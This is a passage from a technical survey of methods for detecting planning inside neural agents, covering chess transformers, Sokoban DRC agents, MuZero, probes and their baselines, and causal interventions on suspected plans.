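Another way to get a strong player without search code is to train a network to imitate a planner. Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a deep network that emulates a planning process almost perfectly. Under the definition that requires an agent to form and evaluate plans, whether such a network counts as planning depends on how it produces its imitation.

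Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made the attempt in chess. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish 16, a very strong program that relies on search, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to reproduce Stockfish's judgements, in three versions:

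- One predicts Stockfish's preferred move directly from the position.
- Another takes a position and a move, predicts the value of that move, and plays the legal move with the highest prediction.
- The third predicts the value of a position. To use it, the program works out the position after each legal move and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.

The paper groups all three networks with its "searchless" policies, but the program around the position-value network uses the rules of chess to look one move ahead, which makes it an explicit planner of the shallowest kind under the definition used here. The network that names a move directly is the clearest candidate for an evaluator who wants a non-planner. It was also the weakest in a comparison of small models, solving 65.7 per cent of chess puzzles, against 77.5 for the position-value version and 83.3 for the move-value version.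 Much of that difference seems to come from the amount of training data each version received.

The largest move-value model, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles and reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast games against humans. But in a tournament among programs, it earned a rating of 2299, while Stockfish earned 2711 with the time limit it had used to produce the model's training data. A later study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, found that its chess transformer was also weaker than programs with explicit search. These results don't show whether a model searches internally, since a shallow internal search would also lose to a deep one.

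Memorisation can't explain the student's skill, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. The remaining explanations are a large stock of general rules, some form of internal search, or a mixture. Ruoss and colleagues pointed out that a transformer may learn to spread a repeated computation such as search over its layers. When they varied the depth while keeping the number of parameters fixed, puzzle accuracy was 54.7 per cent with two layers, 40.5 with four, 79.5 with eight, 81.3 with sixteen and 79.5 with 32. We would expect a jump like the one between four and eight layers if the network needed several steps of lookahead, but recognising a complicated pattern can take several layers too.

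The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that works much like AlphaZero, has shown more direct signs of lookahead. It is a student of search in the same sense as MuZero's policy network, because for each position in its training games it learns to reproduce the share of visits that a tree search gave to each move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that a Leela policy network represents later moves of the solution to a chess puzzle and that its choice of the first move depends on these representations. According to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), the version Jenner's team examined receives only the current board, so the lookahead has to take place within a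 single pass.

Even when a student has learned to look ahead, the result may not determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's policy network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. These puzzles also showed the signs of lookahead that Jenner and colleagues had described. The last layers shifted towards safer play, and 87.3 per cent of the dropped solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from safe play, the network recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions.

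An imitation student is therefore doubtful as a negative case, and individual Leela moves are doubtful as positive ones. In thousands of known positions, Leela's network appears to represent a good line of play and judge it favourably, but it chooses a different move. An evaluator who labels the whole network a planner and counts each of these moves as a planned decision will record misses that may not be the detector's errors.

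### How the DRC works

The DRC is the most closely studied positive case among agents without search code. An encoder turns the board into a grid of numbers, which three recurrent layers then process. Each layer is a ConvLSTM, which keeps a memory for every square of the board and updates it from the neighbouring squares. Learned multipliers called gates control how much of the old memory stays and how much new information enters.

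One pass through the three layers is called a tick, and the agent runs three ticks for every move. If i is the encoded board at time t and s is the combined memory of the layers, then

s(t, n) = f(i(t), s(t, n − 1)), for n = 1, 2, 3

where f is the same set of weights at every tick. The memory left after the third tick is the starting memory for the next move, so a computation can continue from one move to the next. The output of the top layer feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick, and every layer also receives a summary of the whole board, which lets distant squares affect one another quickly. After the last tick, a small network converts the result into a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied solved 97.3 per cent of unfamiliar levels.

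Nothing in this design is specific to planning, so its label has to come from examining the trained network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed examination. It studies the weights of a DRC with three layers and three ticks and explains how the network builds a route for a box.

Each layer's memory has 32 channels, each holding one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that store future moves, which they call path channels. In a channel for pushing boxes to the right, for example, a high number on a square means a box on that square will go right. Some channels hold moves that are about to happen and others hold later moves, so the network can store two routes that cross the same square at different times.

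The network constructs a route in these steps:

1. The encoder's weights raise the numbers in path channels on squares near the boxes, the targets and the player. These are the first fragments of a route.
2. Other weights copy a high number from one square to the next in the direction of the channel. The network extends fragments forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time.
3. A further set of weights passes activity from one direction to another, which produces a turn. These weights are smaller, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.
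4. Targets, boxes and walls contribute negative numbers, which stop a fragment from running past a target or into an obstacle.
5. If a fragment reaches a dead end, the negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last steps, which leaves room for another route.
6. Where two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other, and the stronger one wins.
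7. A last group of channels extracts the next action and passes it to the output.

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared at the first tick, and one suppressed the other by the next move. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

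They also tested whether the agent relies on the path channels. When they erased, at each step, what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of channels, they repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the drop was still 41.3 per cent. They also multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. That is good evidence for their account, because they worked out the change from their understanding of the weights.

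The label "planner" seems well supported. The weights that extend a route correspond to how a push changes a box's position, and the negative numbers correspond to impossible moves, so the network predicts consequences and discards plans because of them. One could still dispute whether this process evaluates plans, because the numbers in the path channels don't reflect a route's length. The network usually selects the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner, without ever comparing two totals as MuZero does. But breadth-first search, a textbook planning algorithm, also finds the shortest route by reaching the goal along it first.

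The DRC's label is still less secure than MuZero's. Taufeeque and colleagues call their reverse engineering partial, and they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately, but none of these is the network that Bush and colleagues probed, which saw the board in a different format. An evaluator who wants a DRC whose label doesn't depend on probes should use one of the networks whose weights have been examined.

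The weight-level account also shows that a probe can be accurate while relying partly on the wrong channels. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the earlier probes used the path channels but also channels that merely correlate with the plan. Detecting this required a reference agent with a known mechanism.

### Agents with a known switch

A hybrid agent plans for some decisions and reacts for others. It is useful as a reference agent if its code records which decisions it planned, as agent C's code would at the junctions of its maze.

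The chess player built by Ruoss and colleagues contains such a switch. In an overwhelmingly won position, many moves have a predicted winning chance near 100 per cent, so the network drifted between different ways of winning and sometimes failed to finish the game. To prevent this, the program checks whether the five best moves all have a predicted winning chance above 99 per cent. If they do, and a Stockfish evaluation confirms it, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest.

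The code sorts the decisions into three groups: no search ran, Stockfish ran but did not confirm the network's estimate, or Stockfish chose the move. An evaluator who combined the last two groups would count some moves as planned although the search did not choose them. The switch also creates a confound, since Stockfish takes over only when the game is practically won and a detector could separate the groups by recognising won positions.

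The evaluator could avoid the confound by tossing a coin before each move and giving MuZero its normal number of simulations on heads and none on tails. Searched and unsearched moves would then come from the same kinds of position, and the log of coin tosses would supply the labels. The label for tails would be "no explicit search", because of the open question about the policy network. Even so, a detector meant to respond to the tree search should separate the two groups.

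### Networks built to run a chosen algorithm

An engineer can choose an algorithm and build a network that carries it out, instead of examining a trained network to discover its algorithm. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues presented in 2023, is a compiler that does this. It takes a short program in RASP, a language for describing computations that a transformer can perform, and translates it into weights. The engineer knows what every part of the network does because the compiler constructed each part from the program.

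*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each feature is stored separately, whereas a trained network often stores several features in the same numbers. An interpretability method might succeed on a Tracr model only because the model is so tidy.

Gupta and colleagues therefore train an ordinary transformer to copy the inner workings of a compiled one. They assign each step of the known algorithm to a component of the new network. During training, they run both the algorithm and the new network on one input, the base, but replace the value at one step with the value it takes on another input, the source. They penalise the new network whenever its output differs from the algorithm's.

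Their example is the function 3x + 2. Suppose the algorithm first computes 3x and then adds 2, the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 4. The output for the base is 5. If we replace the intermediate value 3 with the source's value, 12, the output becomes 14. The new network should also return 14 when we make the same replacement in the component assigned to 3x. If it returns 5, its answer doesn't depend on that component.

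An older version of this training stopped there, so components with no assigned step could still contribute to the answer. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty to prevent this. They replace the activations of an unassigned component in the same way and penalise the network if its output changes. In the example, the output should remain 5. A third penalty keeps the network's answers correct when no activations are replaced. The team trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until these replacements gave the right output every time on a separate set of inputs. The weights of the resulting networks have nearly the same distribution as those of naturally trained networks.

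The guarantee covers only inputs like those in training and replacements with values from other real inputs. When Gupta and colleagues instead set all the unassigned components to their average values at once, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 per cent. On one task with numerical answers it fell to zero, although nearly all the answers were still within 0.5 of the original. They consider such tests aggressive enough to disturb any realistic network, but the results mean that the known algorithm may not fully describe what the network does. The method also fixes only which component carries out a step, not how that component represents the step internally, which a probe has to find.

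Testing on networks with known circuits can settle comparisons that were previously unresolved. Earlier researchers compared two methods for locating the parts of a network responsible for a task, mostly using circuits that people had identified by hand, and found no clear winner. On InterpBench, where the circuits are known, one method was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

None of the 16 main models contains a planning algorithm. Their tasks include counting words by length, removing repeated symbols and detecting spam keywords. InterpBench has since grown to 86 models, with additions such as reversing a sequence or testing whether numbers are prime. One model identifies which person in a sentence is the indirect object. MIB, a benchmark that Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, mostly uses ordinary language models, so it is better suited to comparing interpretability methods than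 to providing planners whose algorithm is known.

The training method doesn't seem to exclude planning, since Gupta and colleagues also used it on an algorithm they had written by hand. An engineer could try it on agent A's maze, for example with an algorithm that lists several routes, adds up the length of each and selects the first step of the shortest. The engineer could then train a second network of the same size to follow a fixed table of moves. The two networks would act identically and have similar weights, but only the first would plan, which is the comparison most needed for testing a planning detector. It is an open question whether training would succeed for an algorithm of this kind.

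The engineer would also have to choose an algorithm that fits the definition of planning. A simpler program could give the exit a distance of 0 and have each layer set every other square's distance to one more than the lowest distance among its neighbours. After k layers, every square within k steps of the exit has the right distance, and the agent can move to the neighbour with the lowest number. This program evaluates every option correctly but never stores a route. If plans have to be sequences of actions, it arguably doesn't plan, and a detector that looks for a stored path would be right to reject it. The evaluator needs to decide on the label before running the detector.

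## Detectors that read future behaviour from internal states

An agent that chooses a route before it starts moving has to store that route somewhere. One kind of planning detector uses a probe to look for the stored route. An investigator records the agent's activations at one moment and trains the probe to predict from them what the agent will do several moves later.

### Training and scoring a probe

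Bush and colleagues trained probes on the DRC to predict, for each square, either the direction in which the agent will next step onto it or the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Their ResNet probes predict the same things. Each probe has five possible outputs: up, down, left, right and never.

The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so researchers can assign them only after the episode ends. Bush and colleagues let the trained agent play 3,000 levels and recorded its activations after the last tick of every move. They then labelled every square at every move of each episode. For example, if the agent's next push from a square is nine moves away and goes right, the square is labelled "right" until the push happens. The label then changes to the direction of the following push from that square, or to "never" if there isn't one.

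Bush and colleagues' DRC holds 32 numbers for each square in each layer, so a linear probe needs 32 weights for each of the five answers, or 160 in all. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more probable. The probe uses the same weights for every square of the board, and the researchers tested it on play from 1,000 other levels.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by giving that answer everywhere. Bush and colleagues therefore used a score called macro F1 instead of accuracy. For each answer, precision is the share of the probe's uses of that answer that are correct, and recall is the share of the squares with that label that the probe finds. They combine into

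F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the five F1 scores, so "up" counts as much as "never" even though "up" is much rarer. A probe that always predicts "never" scores 0 on the four directions, so its macro F1 is below 0.2.

### Why the present contains the future

Even a very high score does not show that the probe has found a plan. Let s be the complete present state, including any memory the agent carries over from earlier moves. If the policy is deterministic, the present action is π(s). If the environment is deterministic too, the next state is also a function of s, which we can write as F(s). The state after n moves is F applied n times, or Fⁿ(s), and the action that the agent takes there is

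aₙ = π(Fⁿ(s))

Every future action is therefore a function of the present state, and this is as true of a reactive agent as of a planner.

Now suppose that the activations g preserve the state, meaning that two different states never produce the same activations. Then some function D recovers the state from the activations, s = D(g), and

aₙ = π(Fⁿ(D(g)))

The activations contain enough information to determine all of the agent's future moves, even if the agent has never computed them. A probe powerful enough to learn the combined function on the right would predict every move.

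Sokoban has no chance events, and Bush et al. and Chung et al. both had their trained agents always take the most probable action, so the derivation applies to their experiments. Where chance plays a part, the present state determines only the probabilities of future actions, but a probe can still predict those actions better than by guessing.

Planning can make information about the future easier to extract from the complete state, because the agent has already worked through some of the steps in Fⁿ. It cannot add information that the state doesn't already contain, so only ease of extraction, measured against a baseline, can count as evidence of planning.

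### A perfect score for a lookup table

A probe can badly mislead us about Agent B, which follows a table of 40 moves through the maze. Suppose B's program marks its place in the table with a list of 40 numbers, one for each square, where the current square is 1 and the rest are 0. We train a linear probe on these numbers to predict B's fifth move from now.

With this input, the probe has a separate weight for each pair of square and answer. If B's table takes it right, right, up, left and up from square 17, the probe only needs a large weight between square 17 and "up" to get the fifth move right. The same works for every other square, so this small linear probe scores 100 per cent on an agent that never plans.

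The table shows how the probe would do in some comparisons.

| Input to the probe | What it has to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| B's 40 numbers | B's fifth move | 100% |
| B's 40 numbers, for squares left out of the probe's training | B's fifth move | No better than chance |
| The row and column of B's square | B's fifth move | Well below 100% in a winding maze |
| The 40 numbers of a copy of B with random moves in its table | B's fifth move | 100% |
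| B's 40 numbers | A random direction assigned to each square | 100% |

The 2026 study *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* lists claims about emergent planning that closely follow Bush and colleagues' findings. One claim requires probes to do substantially better than "an appropriate baseline". The appropriate baseline depends on where a false positive might come from.

Bush and colleagues' baseline is a probe that receives the raw observation instead of the activations. Whether it exposes the false positive in B depends on how B observes its position. If B observes the same list of 40 numbers, the baseline probe also scores 100 per cent, so the activations bring no gain. But if B observes its row and column, a linear baseline probe has only two numbers and cannot fit the bends of the maze. The probe on the activations then scores much higher, even though B has only converted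 these coordinates into a place in a table.

An untrained-network baseline catches this second case. The investigator keeps the network's architecture, replaces the trained weights with random ones, and feeds in the observations from the trained agent's episodes. The labels must still describe what the trained agent did, because predicting an untrained agent's wandering would be a different problem. For B, the equivalent is a copy with random moves in its table. The copy produces the same 40 numbers as B on every square, so the probe scores 100 per cent again. This baseline addresses false positives that come from the architecture and its input encoding.

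A control task addresses false positives that come from the probe itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed such tasks in 2019 for probes that read parts of speech from language models. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them well only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In B's maze, the probe scores 100 per cent on both tasks, so its selectivity is zero.

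Hewitt and Liang also found that the most accurate probe may not be the most informative. In the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly better than probes on the second but were much less selective.

Whole Sokoban boards rarely recur, so if a control task gave each board its own random labels, no probe could predict the labels of new boards, and even a very large probe would look selective. An investigator could instead assign a random direction to each arrangement of the nine squares around a position, since many of these arrangements recur across levels.

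### The Sokoban probes and their baseline

The macro F1 scores below are averages of the F1 scores that Bush and colleagues report for each answer. The ranges cover the three layers of the DRC. A one-square probe receives the numbers for the square in question, and a nine-square probe also receives the numbers for the eight squares around it.

| What the probe predicts | Observation, one square | Activations, one square | Observation, nine squares | Activations, nine squares |
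|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's next step onto the square | 0.23 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.46 | 0.88–0.90 |
| The next push of a box off the square | 0.25 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.52 | 0.94–0.95 |

The probes on the activations do far better than the one-square baseline, but that baseline is very weak. A square's observation has only seven possible values, such as a wall or a box on a target, so the baseline probe makes the same prediction for every square with the same contents. The activations for a square, by contrast, already include information from much of the board.

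The nine-square probes make the comparison fairer. The extra squares double the baseline's score but add little to the score from activations. Bush and colleagues found the same pattern with windows of 25 and 49 squares, and concluded that the network stores its information about a square at that square's own position.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain these scores, because the one-square probe has only 160 weights and the training data contain about 6.8 million labels (107,000 moves with 64 labelled squares each). A control task would probably change little. An untrained DRC would be a more useful comparison, because convolutions spread information across the board even when their weights are random.

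Bush and colleagues saved the agent after every million transitions of its early training and trained new probes on each version. The probes' scores rose steeply early on, which suggests that the architecture alone does not account for them. But each probe predicted the behaviour of the version it was trained on, so the scores may also have risen because the agent's behaviour became more regular.

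They also tried other descriptions of the same behaviour. The one-square probes did moderately worse at predicting the direction in which the agent leaves a square than the direction from which it steps onto the square. Both descriptions trace the same path through the level, so the difference lies mainly in how the network stores the path. The derivation allows this sort of evidence because it concerns how easily information can be extracted, not whether it is present.

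### Looking for a plan in the wrong format

A probe can also miss a plan if the investigator guesses its format wrongly. Bush and colleagues tested another plausible format, a list of actions in the order the agent will take them. They trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. Each probe received a whole layer of the network, 8 × 8 × 32 numbers, and had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a one-square probe. These larger probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw observation.

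Bush and colleagues concluded that this agent does not plan by forming a timed list of actions. Their other probes suggest that it stores something closer to a map with arrows. Finding the seventh action from such a map requires starting at the agent's square and following the arrows one after another, which a linear probe cannot do. The map may also contain several routes without showing which one the agent will take first.

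An investigator who had tried only the timed list would have reported no sign of planning, which would be a false negative if the DRC is correctly labelled a planner. Testing only for a map of arrows could similarly miss planning in MuZero, whose search produces sequences of actions in order and doesn't require such a map.

The same thing happened with Othello-GPT, a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the first probes to recover the board from its activations were nonlinear, so the probes might have computed the board themselves. Linear probes later succeeded too, but only when researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

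The layer matters as much as the format. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC with nine layers and one tick per move. Its pushes were clearly readable only in layers six to eight, and its own movements only in layers eight and nine, so a detector that reads the fifth layer would miss both. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a similar effect in a six-layer transformer trained on records of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The accuracy of linear probes for the current subgoal rose from 30 per cent to about 50 per cent halfway through the network. After long training, it fell again near the output.

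Trying many formats and layers until one works raises the false-positive rate. If an investigator tests four formats on nine layers, and each of the 36 probes has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84 per cent. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent. The investigator should fix the format and layer beforehand, or run the whole search on reference agents that do not plan and count how often any probe gives a false alarm.

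### Four kinds of agent in one comparison

Chung and colleagues have come closest to trying this kind of detector on a panel of different agents. They applied one procedure to all four of their Sokoban agents: MuZero, Thinker, the DRC and the convolutional IMPALA agent. They wanted to forecast what agents will do so that people can step in before an accident, and did not try to detect planning.

Chung and colleagues recorded up to 50,000 moves from each trained agent to train a predictor and 10,000 to test it. The predictor was a convolutional network followed by a three-layer transformer, so it was far more powerful than a linear probe. It received the current board and action in the baseline condition, and also what the researchers call the agent's inner state in the other condition. It had to predict the next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right.

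| Agent | Inner state given to the predictor | Gain in predicting actions |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The imagined path that the search visited most | From 40% to 87% |
| Thinker | All imagined paths and a summary of the search tree | Similar to MuZero's |
| DRC | The hidden states at every tick | Moderate |
| IMPALA | The output of the last convolutional layer | Moderate |

The scoring rule makes the gap for MuZero look wider than it is for single moves. If errors on the five moves were independent, 40 per cent would correspond to 83 per cent accuracy per move, and 87 per cent would correspond to 97 per cent. The gain is still large, especially because MuZero searches again before every move and may abandon the path it visited most.

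Chung and colleagues offered two explanations for the moderate gains from the DRC and IMPALA. The agents may store plans in their activations, or their activations may only describe the present state in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw board. The researchers left the question open because settling it would require studying the networks' inner workings.

The second explanation can produce a false positive that none of the baselines discussed so far would rule out. A reactive network may learn to recognise that a box stands next to a target with free space behind it, because that feature helps it choose the present move. The same feature also makes the next few moves easier to predict. An untrained network would lack the feature, and the feature would not help predict random labels, so the gain would remain in both comparisons. Intervening on the activations would give a different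 kind of evidence.

The IMPALA agent has no memory, so its next five actions depend only on the current board. With enough data and a good enough predictor, the baseline would reach 100 per cent and the activations could not improve on it. The gain in the experiment therefore reflects how much the activations help a particular predictor given at most 50,000 examples.

If we used these results as a planning detector, we would have to decide how large a gain counts as planning. A threshold between the moderate gains and MuZero's would miss the DRC, while one low enough to include the DRC would probably also include IMPALA, whose label as a non-planner is uncertain.

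The comparison is also not blind. Chung and colleagues knew how MuZero works, so they could take the most visited path directly from its search tree. This path is an ordered list of actions, the same format as the target, so the predictor mostly had to copy it. For the DRC and IMPALA, the predictor had to extract any useful information from grids of activations. The difference between the agents therefore reflects both whether an agent plans and whether the investigator already knows where the plan is and how to read it.

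The world models were also unusually readable, because Chung and colleagues trained them to reproduce the whole board, including features that do not affect rewards. An ordinary MuZero has no such objective. A blind test would need to read all the agents in the same way, for example through the activations of comparable layers, without using the search code.

In another experiment, they trained separate world models for the DRC and IMPALA. The agents did not use these models to choose actions. The researchers ran each agent for five steps inside its world model and gave the resulting path to the predictor. With accurate world models, predictions for both agents were even better than those for MuZero and Thinker. The researchers' simulation therefore made IMPALA's future behaviour as easy to predict as a planner's.

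Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Using the agent's internal state improved the predictions for MuZero and Thinker but not for the DRC or IMPALA. They suggested that the last two agents ignore the blue square because it doesn't affect their rewards. The result is weak evidence about planning, because an agent could plan its route without representing the colour of the floor.

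### Fifty steps ahead in ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, tried to read an agent's behaviour much further ahead. They built ForageWorld, a survival game on a 96-by-96 grid in which the agent must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators while seeing only the squares around it. Their agent is model-free, and a recurrent layer of 512 units serves as its memory.

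Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict the agent's position a given number of steps later, relative to where it started the episode, and other decoders to recover its past positions. They trained the decoders on the first three-quarters of each episode and tested them on the last quarter. The decoders did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into both the past and the future, which the researchers took as support for long-range memory and planning.

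There is a simpler possibility. If p(t) is the agent's position at time t, its position after d more steps is

p(t + d) = p(t) + [p(t + d) − p(t)]

The first term on the right is the agent's present position, and only the bracketed term describes where it will go. An agent that moves one square at a time stays fairly close to its present position for a while, so a decoder given only p(t) can predict p(t + d) quite well.

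A decoder can appear to predict an agent's future position even when the agent has no plans. For example, a hypothetical agent that wanders at random over the whole arena is typically about √50, or seven, squares from where it was 50 steps earlier. A decoder that returns the agent's present position will therefore be off by about seven squares when predicting 50 steps ahead, while one that always guesses the centre of the arena will be off by about 39. The first decoder would do equally well 50 steps into the past, which fits the similar range that Simmons-Edler and colleagues found in both directions.

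They varied the number of arenas to check that the decoders did not rely on features of particular arenas. They also compared full networks with networks that had most of their connections removed, and the sparse networks were somewhat easier to decode. For chance level, they used a baseline derived from the agent's average displacement. How strict this baseline is depends on whether it represents guessing an average position or the distance the agent usually covers in the interval. They do not report a decoder that receives only the agent's present position, which would be the most direct test of the simpler explanation.

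Two of the paper's other results favour it. Decoding relative to the agent, instead of its starting point, stayed at chance level. If this target was simply the displacement from the agent's current square, the decoders failed to find the part of the prediction that concerns the future. But the paper also describes the target as relative to the agent's body orientation, and a linear decoder may fail because it cannot account for the agent's turning.

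The other result concerns an extra objective in the main experiments, which trained the network to output its present position relative to the starting point. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this objective, decoding of past and future positions dropped to chance. The agent did worse in large arenas, but its movement patterns changed little. A detector based on this decoding would therefore classify two agents with similar movements differently, depending on whether they were trained to output their position. It could be giving a false positive for the agent trained with the objective or a false negative for the one trained without it, and ForageWorld provides no independent label to decide between them.

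### Further controls from language-model agents

Much of the probing work from 2026 concerns language models that act as agents, but some of its controls would also suit reinforcement learning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports probes that predict GPT-OSS-20B's next N moves on a grid. The best probe predicted the next move with 66 per cent accuracy and all of the next five with 7.3 per cent. Random guessing among four directions would get all five right about 0.1 per cent of the time (0.25⁵).

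A predictor can easily beat this baseline without any information about the agent's plans. If an agent continues in the same direction on 60 per cent of its moves, a predictor that picks a direction at random and repeats it five times will be right in 0.25 × 0.6⁴, or 3.2 per cent, of cases. A fairer baseline would use the agent's movement habits. Chung and colleagues partly did this by giving their baseline predictor the agent's current action.

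The same evaluation compares probes with one, two and four layers. The reasoning is that the largest probe should do best if the probes are solving the navigation task themselves, but the two-layer probe usually did best. This is useful evidence that the probes were not solving the task, but it isn't conclusive, because a larger probe can also do worse by overfitting its training data.

Elapsed time can also cause false positives. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) swapped the plans of language-model agents and trained a probe on their hidden states to predict how strongly the change would still register a few actions later. The effect faded quickly, so a predictor could do well just by tracking how many actions had passed. The probe was therefore compared with a baseline that used only the step number, and it performed better. The same baseline would make sense in Sokoban, where the number of squares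 labelled "never" grows as the episode goes on. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) likewise compares hidden-state probes with predictors that use only the visible text and other observable data, and it presents its results as predictive rather than causal.

A high probe score also does not show that an agent plans well. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares explicit planners that use different learned world models on a task of pushing a T-shaped block. Across four of the models, the scores of linear probes for the state and the actions differed by less than 0.03 in R², the share of variation that a probe predicts, but the planners' success rates ranged from 49 to 93 per cent.

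*Where's the Plan?* (2026) adds a negative control that changes the task but keeps the same network. Its probes predict later words from a language model's activations in rhyming verse, where planning ahead would help, and in general text. In general text, probes for the eighth token ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies.

For a Sokoban agent, the control levels would have to be about as predictable as the test levels, or the probe might respond to predictability alone. One could pair levels where the nearest push is correct with corridor levels where it would seal off a target, and score the probe separately on each. A probe that has learned only that agents push nearby boxes onto nearby targets would do well on the first kind but fail on the corridor levels.

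## Detectors that intervene on a suspected plan

A network can hold information about its future moves without using it. To test whether an agent depends on a suspected plan, an investigator can change the plan inside the network, leave the agent's observations alone, and watch what the agent does. A large disturbance will change any network's behaviour, so the investigator needs to predict a response that would occur only if the agent were planning rather than reacting by reflex.

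### Lowering the value of an imagined future

A branch-value test checks whether an agent chooses between two options by comparing their predicted outcomes. The investigator gradually lowers the value of the better outcome. A planner should keep its choice while that outcome is still the better one and switch once it becomes worse. A reactive agent should keep making the same move, because it responds to the present situation, which has not changed.

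MuZero is a good agent for this test because the right answer is known from its code. In the Sokoban corridor from the earlier example, the agent can "push" the near box, which seals the corridor, or "clear" it out of the way. For simplicity, this example assumes that the search looks only one move ahead, so each option's value is the value of a single imagined state. MuZero gives 0.8 to the state after clear and 0.5 to the state after push. The evaluator adds a line of code that replaces one or both numbers during the search, leaving the observation, the root state and the priors unchanged.

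| What the evaluator changes | Value after clear | Value after push | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.5 | clear |
| Lowers clear slightly | 0.6 | 0.5 | clear |
| Lowers clear below push | 0.4 | 0.5 | push |
| Lowers both | 0.4 | 0.2 | clear |
| Raises push above clear | 0.8 | 0.9 | push |

The case where both values drop is the most informative. Clear falls to 0.4, as in the row above, but the agent should not switch to push, because push now has an even lower value. An intervention that only disrupts clear, or that acts as a command to push, would make the agent push in both cases.

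The exact switching point depends on the search. MuZero picks the action with the most visits, and its policy network still gives push a prior of 0.6 and clear 0.4. The two options end level when each has N/2 visits and their scores are equal. Without the rescaling of Q and the small logarithmic term in the score, this happens when

Q(clear) − Q(push) = (0.6 − 0.4) × 1.25 × √N / (1 + N/2)

The right-hand side is 0.068 for 50 simulations and 0.018 for 800. With push at 0.5, the agent should therefore switch when clear falls to about 0.57 with 50 simulations and 0.52 with 800. A detector that places the switch at exactly 0.50 would mark some correct decisions as failures.

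In a deeper search, a planner may have a good reason not to switch its first action. Suppose the agent can continue in two ways after clearing the box, one worth 0.8 and the other 0.7. If the evaluator lowers the first value to 0.1, the agent can still clear the box and take the second option. The evaluator can find the correct action by rerunning the search with the new value. An investigator with an opaque agent can't do that, and might mistake the unchanged first action for a lack of planning.

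In an opaque network, an investigator cannot replace a value directly in the code, and instead has to find a direction in the activations that encodes value and push the activations along it. An evaluator can test this method on MuZero, where both kinds of edit are possible. In one run, the evaluator edits an imagined hidden state with a probe vector and lets the prediction function compute a new value. In another, the evaluator replaces the value directly, then compares the agent's actions in the two runs. If replacing the value changes the agent's action but editing the activations does not, the method has missed planning that is certainly there.

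The test has nothing to act on in agent B, which looks up its moves in a table of 40 squares. B stores its present square and the move for it, but no value for any square it might reach. Changing B's marker from square 17 to square 18 may change its move, but only because B then acts as if it were on square 18. Evaluators should decide beforehand whether "not applicable" counts as a negative verdict. With a trained reactive network, they may not notice that the test doesn't apply, because a probe always produces some vector. They could then edit a meaningless one.

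A more troublesome negative case is an agent that stores an estimated value for each action and picks the highest. Q-learning, a common model-free method, produces such agents, and the move-value chess transformer described earlier chooses moves the same way. If the investigator lowers the estimate for clear from 0.8 to 0.4, the agent switches to push. The agent gives the correct action in every row of the table without needing to predict any future state.

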